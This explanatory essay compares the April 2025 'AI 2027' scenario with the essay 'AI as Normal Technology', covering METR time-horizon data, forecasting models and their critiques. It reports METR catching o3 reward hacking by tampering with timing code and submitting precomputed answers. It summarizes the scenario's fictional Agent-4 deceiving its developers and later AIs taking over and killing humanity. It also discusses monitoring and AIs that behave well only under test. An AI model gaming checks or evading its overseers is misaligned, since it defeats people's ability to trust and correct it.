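# The April 2025 debate over AI timelines: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

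## What was in dispute in April 2025, and the evidence available then

In April 2025 two groups published opposing accounts of where artificial intelligence was heading. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in California, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American company automates its own AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Twelve days later the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expected AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they disputed that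 superintelligence is a coherent idea.

The main dates of that spring were these:

- 19 March: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a study of how long a task AI can complete.
- 3 April: *AI 2027* appears.
- 5 April: Meta releases Llama 4.
- 15 April: "AI as Normal Technology" appears.
- 16 April: OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini, and METR publishes its tests of both.
- 17 April: Three researchers announce Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, though its founders expected this to take much longer than *AI 2027* did.

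### Timelines, takeoff and diffusion

People on both sides often argued about several questions as if they were one. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, and it means little unless the forecaster names the level. *AI 2027* starts with the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Its next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which does all the work of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run.

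Takeoff refers to both the transition from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability, and the time this takes. A fast takeoff depends on recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* also treats takeoff as a separate question, forecasting when an automated coder or researcher will arrive but not the later progress to superintelligence.

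Evidence can shift estimates of timelines more than expectations about takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) weighed a METR study of how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. He moved strongly towards shorter timelines, but only moderately towards the view that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. Researchers with a great deal of AI labour may still run short of the computing power their experiments need.

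Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes to organisations, laws and habits that its use requires. Even if a model could read medical scans better than any radiologist tomorrow, hospitals would still have to buy it, regulators would have to approve it, and insurers would have to settle who pays for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor based much of their argument on such delays between a technology's invention and its general use.

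A person can therefore expect a superhuman coder by 2028 and still expect most workplaces to look familiar in 2040. But the questions overlap in AI research. The loop in *AI 2027* needs very little diffusion, because the firms that build the models would also use them for research. Slow adoption in hospitals or courts would not hold it back, at least until the AI has to act on the wider world.

One more distinction caused a good deal of confusion, because of the year in the scenario's title. The mode of a forecast is the single most likely date. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. In a lopsided forecast they can be years apart, as in this invented example for the arrival of some AI milestone:

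| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 13% | 39% |
| 2029 | 9% | 48% |
| 2030 | 7% | 55% |
| Later, or never | 45%, spread thinly over decades | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. Someone with this forecast can consider 2027 the most likely year for the milestone and still put the odds at about three to one against it arriving by the end of that year. The median tends to be later than the mode in AI forecasts because the earliest possible date is close, while progress can stall for many reasons and for a long time.

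The forecasts behind *AI 2027* also covered a wide range of dates. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave overall medians of 2030 and 2028 respectively for the arrival of the superhuman coder, and the median from three professional forecasters was 2033. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Still, 2027 was among the most likely years in every forecast taken directly from their models. The scenario therefore showed a course of events that its authors considered among the most likely, but an arrival in 2029 would not have greatly surprised them.

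### METR's study of time horizons

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, but it is hard to tell from that percentage how much work the model could take over. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) instead measured models' ability in units of human working time.

METR's researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, did most of the longer tasks while being timed, and METR staff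 timed the shortest ones. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated the length. They then ran 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on the tasks, with about eight attempts per model at each task.

For every model the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. It can be written as

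p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the two numbers to be fitted. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point further up the same curve where p is 0.8.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that did best in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Both figures fit a β close to 1, and with that value the formula gives the model roughly a 94% chance of completing a four-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. The gap between the two horizons matters for any claim about replacing workers, because an employer can seldom use an assistant that fails half the time.

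METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and not, as people often assume, how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

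Kwa and colleagues then plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate. For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was about three months. An early analysis covered only two years of models. The researchers judged that extrapolating from so little data "would not be robust", so they collected results for older models to lengthen the series.

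The projected date of a month-long time horizon depended heavily on which doubling rate was used. Going from 59 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes between seven and eight doublings. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, the horizon would reach a month in mid-2029 at the slower rate. At 104 days per doubling, the rate for the 2024 models on the full set of tasks, it would do so in spring 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic used an estimated doubling time of four and a half months in their forecast, which is closer to the faster rate than to the slower one.

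The study's choice of tasks limits what it can show about timelines. Nearly all are software tasks, and a program scores every one, so each has a definite right answer or a number to beat. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas they rated writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. Each additional point lowered the success rate by roughly eight percentage points. But models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, which is some reassurance about the trend, though not for the kind of work the study leaves out.

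A further difficulty is that the time a task takes depends on how well a person knows the project. METR tested models on problems from its own code, which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon is therefore closer to an hour of work by a newcomer than by an experienced employee.

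Statisticians have since examined the method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 and other chat models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons in that easier range, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up, but not growth beyond 30 minutes. The estimated growth rate has otherwise proved more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

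### Llama 4, o3 and o4-mini

The models released that month gave both sides new evidence. Meta offered two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download, and described a far larger one, Behemoth, that was still in training. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 17 billion of them on any one piece of text, so it takes little computation to run for its size. Meta promoted Scout's ability to take in 10 million tokens, or word fragments, at once.

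The dispute concerned LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place, but disclosed in small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. LMArena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also published some 2,000 of the contests for inspection and tightened its rules. The downloadable version of Maverick entered the ranking a few days later in 32nd place. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions.

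This is weak evidence about timelines. Visitors to LMArena vote for the answers they prefer, so a developer can raise a model's rank by changing the tone and length of its answers without making it better at practical work. METR's list of the models in its series does not include Llama 4. Sceptics could fairly point out that Meta had an enormous budget and still produced a disappointing model, which is a reason to doubt that spending alone guarantees progress. But this was evidence more about Meta than about the best models, and OpenAI's release came only eleven days later.

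o3 and the smaller, cheaper o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards attempts that turn out right. The novelty was that they could use tools in the middle of their reasoning: they could search the web, run code, or crop and enlarge an image. OpenAI also reported that it had put about ten times as much computing power into this kind of training as before, and that performance had kept rising.

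METR measured a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half for o3. On an updated set of tasks, o3's horizon was about 1.8 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and o4-mini's was about 1.5 times. OpenAI released o3 less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Growth at the seven-month rate would have raised the horizon to 65 to 70 minutes in that time, and growth at the faster rate to about 80, so o3 exceeded both projections. Its 80% horizon was still only about 20 minutes. METR had little time to test the models and ran them with simple software. It expected more effort to bring higher scores, according to a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

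METR also caught o3 cheating. On some tasks that asked for a faster program, the model tampered with the code that measured the time, or found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and submitted it as its own. METR calls this reward hacking, and wrote in June 2025 that it had seen increasingly clear examples over the previous few months. It found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's attempts on RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks within the suite, and in under 1% of attempts on the larger set of general software tasks. METR scored an attempt as a failure when it detected cheating, so those attempts did not inflate the published horizon. They did show that a model can get a high automatic score without doing what the person who set the task wanted.

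On timelines, o3 was stronger evidence for the faster trend than Llama 4 was against it. But o3 was a single model, and its result had a wide margin of error. It also didn't show whether the speed-up extended beyond work that a program can check. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where success can be scored automatically, and METR's suite consists of such tasks. If the new training mainly improved that kind of work, horizons could double every three or four months on the suite but considerably more slowly on ordinary office work.

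The best models now score far higher than those of April 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people where the work calls for judgement.

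## AI 2027: the scenario and the models behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stays three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world. It trains a model called Agent-1 with about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. Agent-1 is particularly good at helping with AI research, so OpenBrain can develop its next models faster than its competitors.

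Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. In February Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the US government starts watching OpenBrain's security much more closely. Agent-3, the first superhuman coder, follows in March, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By late summer the company has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those the company tried to give it. The team also finds signs that Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. An employee leaks the findings, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

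The story splits at this decision. In the "race" ending, the committee continues because China is only months behind. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is superintelligent by the end of 2027, wins the government's trust and strikes a sham peace deal with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 the AIs kill humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and brings in outside researchers, who build models with reasoning that people can read. These models also lead to superintelligence, but it obeys its overseers, and a very small group of people ends up with enormous power.

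The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises.

In November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been their mode, not their median. One of them writes in *Comments on AI 2027* that the team chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when the project began. By publication his median had moved to early 2028, though he still gave a superhuman coder nearly a 50% chance by the end of 2027, and each of the other authors gave it at least about 20%. By then it was too late to rewrite the whole story to take place a year later, according to a comment quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027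 timeline forecasts*. The team therefore chose the date before the models were finished, and could use them only to check whether it was plausible.

The scenario's details are weaker predictions than its date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said he and his co-authors tried to depict what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timelines, misalignment and the government's involvement. They then added details, each of which they knew was unlikely, such as the exact goals the AI develops.

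### Extrapolating the time horizon

Under Lifland and Jurkovic's standard for the superhuman coder, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend. It starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes in March 2025. The forecaster chooses the horizon that a superhuman coder would need and counts the doublings required to reach it. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 working months, or about 250 hours, which is about ten doublings from 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the model reaches that horizon after about 45 months.

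Lifland put a 45% chance, and Jurkovic a 40% chance, on a faster course in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Both gave 10% to a gradual slowdown and the rest to a constant rate. On the faster course, ten doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 29 months.

Lifland set the requirement much higher. He thought a superhuman coder would have to handle real projects of about six months. He raised the figure to 10 working years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people whose times set the scale were not the best engineers. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. The table applies both forecasters' central requirements to both courses.

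| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant rate | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |

Raising the requirement eightyfold delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by 28 months at a constant rate, but by only about eight months on the accelerating curve. Anyone who accepts the accelerating curve will therefore expect an early date almost regardless of how much a superhuman coder has to be able to do.

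The full model makes three further adjustments. It adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they have released. It also accounts for AI's own contribution to research, which the forecasters express as an AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI's help produces as much software progress as five weeks without it. The forecasters attributed half of AI progress to software and half to growing computing power, so a multiplier of 5 would make AI as a whole improve about three times as fast. In the simulation, the multiplier rises from about 1.1 in early 2025 to 5.5 (Jurkovic) or 8.5 (Lifland) when the superhuman coder arrives.

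The forecasters ran the simulation many times, drawing each value from a range. Both of their simulated medians fell in 2027, Lifland's in August. Their overall medians of 2030 and 2028 were later because they also allowed for influences outside the model, which Lifland thought more likely to slow progress than to speed it up.

### Titotal's critique and the code error

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of these models. Its main target was the accelerating curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even an endless series of doublings takes a finite time:

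4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite by December 2028. The ten doublings at a constant rate also take 45 months, but this is a coincidence. The sum doesn't include the starting horizon, so an AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work in March 2025 would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15 minutes.

The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. On the starting value, it argued that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. An AI with a 15-second horizon is about six doublings behind one with a 15-minute horizon. On this view, its first doubling would take about 8.5 months, and it would need about 40 months to reach a 15-minute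 horizon. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't establish that growth accelerates.

AI 2027 gives two arguments that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, will at some point grow faster than steady doubling. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The second is that later doublings may require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and the ability to notice mistakes. AI 2027 predicts that those abilities will carry over from one long task to another, which would make the later doublings easier.

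Neither argument indicates when the acceleration begins, and the forecast for 2027 depends on it beginning almost at once. Lifland's intuition was that it would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He estimated the difficulty of successive doublings before working out what curve his estimates implied, and they suggested that the published curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He still concluded that some kind of acceleration deserved a higher probability than the 45% he had given it. The project also agreed with titotal that many different curves fit METR's data and lead to very different dates.

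Titotal's other important test was to run the model backwards. The results matched past time horizons poorly, and in earlier years the progress multiplier fell below 1, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. This was largely due to a coding error. Lifland had intended the speed-up itself, the multiplier minus 1, to grow exponentially. With his values, it would have risen from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, it would have been √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, so the simulated AIs sped up research far too early. At the halfway point, the multiplier was √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

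Correcting this one error delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. The project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The changes they prompted, together with a few smaller fixes by the authors, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A 30% chance is still serious, but the correction is as large as many of the disagreements between forecasters. The accelerating curve fitted past data much better after the correction. The authors attributed this to luck because they had not run this test before publishing.

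They also conceded that a graph they had circulated widely, which showed time horizons rising towards a superhuman coder in 2027, was a simplified curve drawn to illustrate the scenario and not an output of the model. The code for that curve contained a separate error.

### From benchmarks to real engineering

Lifland gave more weight to the second model, which he and Jurkovic call benchmarks and gaps. It begins by estimating when an AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's small set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve with an assumed ceiling to past scores, which projected a date of 2026. In the simulation, each forecaster entered a personal range of dates instead of using that result directly. Titotal objected that this left the benchmark with no real function, and the authors largely agreed.

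The rest of the model lists what such an AI would still lack. The forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, made its own estimates with the same method.

| Ability still missing | Lifland (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
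| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic tests or precise instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Sufficient speed and low cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's figures add up to about three and a half years of work at the 2024 pace, and FutureSearch's to more than six. Help from AI shortens both. The model's forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder was late 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and early 2032 with FutureSearch's. FutureSearch's overall median was later, in 2033, because governments might intervene or the leading companies might have setbacks.

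*Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (Schwarz, 2025) explains why FutureSearch expected slower progress. The largest disagreement was over feedback. Developers train models on work that a test or a human rater can judge quickly. If a project takes a person six months, Schwarz argued, producing examples of such work or checking an AI's attempts may take about as long. He also doubted that skill with small programs would carry over to changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line codebase. He expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic had started from an estimate of fiftyfold.

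Lifland shared part of this doubt. He wrote that progress on easily checked benchmark tasks had repeatedly surprised him, but that the effects on real work had been smaller than he expected. His 80% range for the feedback gap ran from under a month to almost four years. Jurkovic looked for evidence in METR's ratings of how messy its tasks were. On tasks of under an hour, the best models' success rates on the messier tasks lagged those on the cleaner ones by 15 months. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. This suggests a gap of months rather than many years, but none of METR's tasks was as messy as writing a good research paper, so the lag could be much greater for the work FutureSearch had in mind.

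### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate what follows. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher in skill and, like the superhuman coder, has thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers. The superintelligent AI researcher comes after that and is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher. The last milestone is superintelligence, which has a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

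For each step, AI 2027 first estimates how long human researchers would need without AI's help or any increase in computing power. It then estimates the progress multiplier at each milestone.

| Milestone | Human-only time to the next | Multiplier | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
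| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | | 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The multiplier climbs during each step. If it grows exponentially from a to b as the work advances, a step that would take people H years takes

t = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

For the first step this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years, or about five months. The second step takes three and a half months and the third takes two, so research that would take humans alone more than a century is done in less than a year. The simulation drew the human-only times from wide ranges. It gave a median of about one year, with an 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

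The 19-year estimate assumes diminishing returns. AI 2027 supposes that human researchers would need ten years to produce an AI equal to the company's median researcher and five more to produce a superhuman one, which increases total effort by half. The next step is twice as large, so AI 2027 assumes that total effort grows by half twice, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. If the gap between the median researcher and the superhuman one were ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years. The 95-year estimate for the last step is even less certain, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million.

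These figures imply that each doubling of total research effort produces about four doublings in the value of the AIs' research labour. Progress on fixed hardware can keep accelerating only while that number is above one. Tom Davidson, whose earlier takeoff model influenced this one, estimated it at 2 in 2022 and had lowered that to 1.2 by 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought he gave too little weight to improvements that let AI do new things, which are harder to measure than savings in computation.

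The evidence for the multipliers was thin. For the superhuman coder, AI 2027 listed ways that abundant programming would save computing power, such as stopping failed experiments early, and multiplied guesses for each to get 5.8, rounded down to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which AI 2027 rejected as too high in favor of two other estimates, 26 and 24. The first started with researchers working 30 times as fast on the same hardware. Small informal polls suggested that the shortage of computing power would cut the gain to about sevenfold. Adjustments for the AIs' numbers and talent, and for the blind spots that identical copies share, raised it to 26. The second estimate started from a survey of five current or former employees of AI companies. The two estimates are close, but both use an adjustment for talent based on a survey of eight of the authors' friends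 and acquaintances in the industry.

### Whether the slowest step limits research

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If 5% of the work stays at its old pace, the job can go at most 20 times as fast. A 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if the unimproved share is below 0.05%, or about one hour in a working year.

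Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objected that AI research involves varied work, including collecting data, designing tests and judging the quality of answers in fields such as law, and that some of this work will resist automation longer than the rest.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a version of the argument in the forecast. Even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI couldn't speed it up, they argued, research could still go more than twice as fast if AI chose much better experiments, because researchers would learn more from each one. Newman replied that good judgement about experiments would probably come late, and that it can't make up for every other bottleneck.

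The discussion that followed changed Newman's view. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it is good at whatever would otherwise hold research back. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone was reached. But the broader definition also makes the milestones harder to reach. Newman now took even the superhuman coder to be close to a general human-level AI, which people would have to build without a superhuman coder's help. His objection became more a reason to expect later arrival dates and a longer human-only time between the first two milestones than a reason to reject the multipliers.

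He also suspected that the forecast underestimated delays, as plans for large projects usually do. Lifland accepted that this might bias the method, but his own past forecasts had underestimated progress. Over three years he had moved his median for human-level AI from about 2060 to about 2031, partly because he had underpredicted both benchmark scores and real-world effects.

Newman's remaining doubt about takeoff was that AI labour can't quickly increase some inputs, such as computing power and real-world data. An AI that runs 30 times as fast still has to wait for its experiments to finish, so a multiplier of 25 or 250 requires it to learn far more from each one. AI 2027 inferred that this was possible from the large differences its authors saw between good and excellent human researchers, and assumed that the pattern continues well beyond the human range. If the multiplier stayed at 5,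 the 118 years of human research between the superhuman coder and superintelligence would take almost 24 years.

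## The case for slower change: AI as Normal Technology and the founders of Mechanize

Even if an AI company automated its own research in 2027, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect most of the economic effects to take decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, groups AI with important technologies such as electricity and the internet. By "normal," they mean that people can adapt to AI and stay in control of it, as they did with earlier inventions, without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

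### What slows each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effects into four stages. Invention produces methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's spread through the economy. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan listed an example of each stage, a way to measure it and what limits its speed.

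| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps professionals | Capable models are often unreliable, and the last steps to a working product are hard |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
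| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

AI as Normal Technology relies least on limits to the speed of invention. It points out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and that new ideas find it harder to break through in fields that publish more papers. But it argues that AI helps or harms people mainly when someone deploys it, so its case for slow effects would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

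*AI as Normal Technology* uses self-driving cars as its main example of a limit on innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars use a similar loop. A better car can drive in harder conditions, where it collects better data for the next round of improvements. This process took more than two decades because errors on the road are dangerous, so each round could be only somewhat larger than the last.

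Most jobs are less dangerous than driving, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar loops in them. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, so developers may have to learn each industry, or even each firm, separately. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes this to mean that each round of AI progress would have to wait until people had widely deployed the previous one. It also includes the counter-argument that an AI that becomes excellent at coding may acquire general skills that let it advance in other fields with little feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic's accelerating curve relies on a similar transfer of skills.

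Benchmarks can make these loops look unnecessary. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and there is no single correct answer to score. "AI as Normal Technology" concludes that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. The same doubt applies to METR's time horizons.

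Where mistakes have serious consequences, adoption can lag decades behind invention. The authors had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, built a more complex model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was available in old records but couldn't help detect sepsis in patients who hadn't yet been diagnosed.

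Surveys can also exaggerate how much people use AI for ordinary work. One study found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that people got about 25% more done in the hours they used AI. The overall gain was small because those hours were few, and a single survey can't show how quickly they will increase.

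"AI as Normal Technology" compares the diffusion of AI to the electrification of factories. According to the economic historian Paul David, electricity did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their plants around production lines, and they then had to change how they organised, hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes. They expect people to move to other work as automated tasks become cheap, and that work to increasingly consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they do it.

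### Power, control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and consider it more important than intelligence for judging how AI will affect the world. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare an AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

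Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. But people would lose control only if capable systems acquired a great deal of power and then used it against human interests. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop AI from acquiring power, and rely on alignment to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on keeping AI from gaining that power.

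They also argue that chess is a poor guide to what AI can achieve elsewhere. Fast calculation wins chess games, but in many other fields chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit. This leads to two testable predictions:

- AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. This applies particularly to teams of humans, and especially to those with simple automated tools.
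- AI will also not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The condition about self-interest excludes a lot of evidence. In one earlier study of dangerous capabilities, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity. "AI as Normal Technology" considers such tests uninformative because people often give to charity willingly. By that standard, a chatbot that changes opinions or raises donations is weak evidence against the prediction. The paper also leaves open how far to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience.

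"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people can keep control of AI, but this depends on its prediction that AI will not greatly surpass people who use AI. It also argues that alignment is unlikely to prevent misuse, since a model often lacks the context to judge a request. For example, a marketer and a fraudster may ask for the same persuasive email. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people from the fraudster without making the model useless to the marketer.

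"AI as Normal Technology" proposes handling accidents and misaligned AI with methods from other kinds of engineering. Developers can audit a system before release, monitor it afterwards, and add circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. They can also give it access only to what its task requires, which cybersecurity calls the principle of least privilege. None of this depends on the AI having good goals. Organisations also test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would not get a more important job. This wouldn't screen out an AI that behaves well only during testing, but the paper treats deception as an engineering problem and expects that better AI will also help to detect it.

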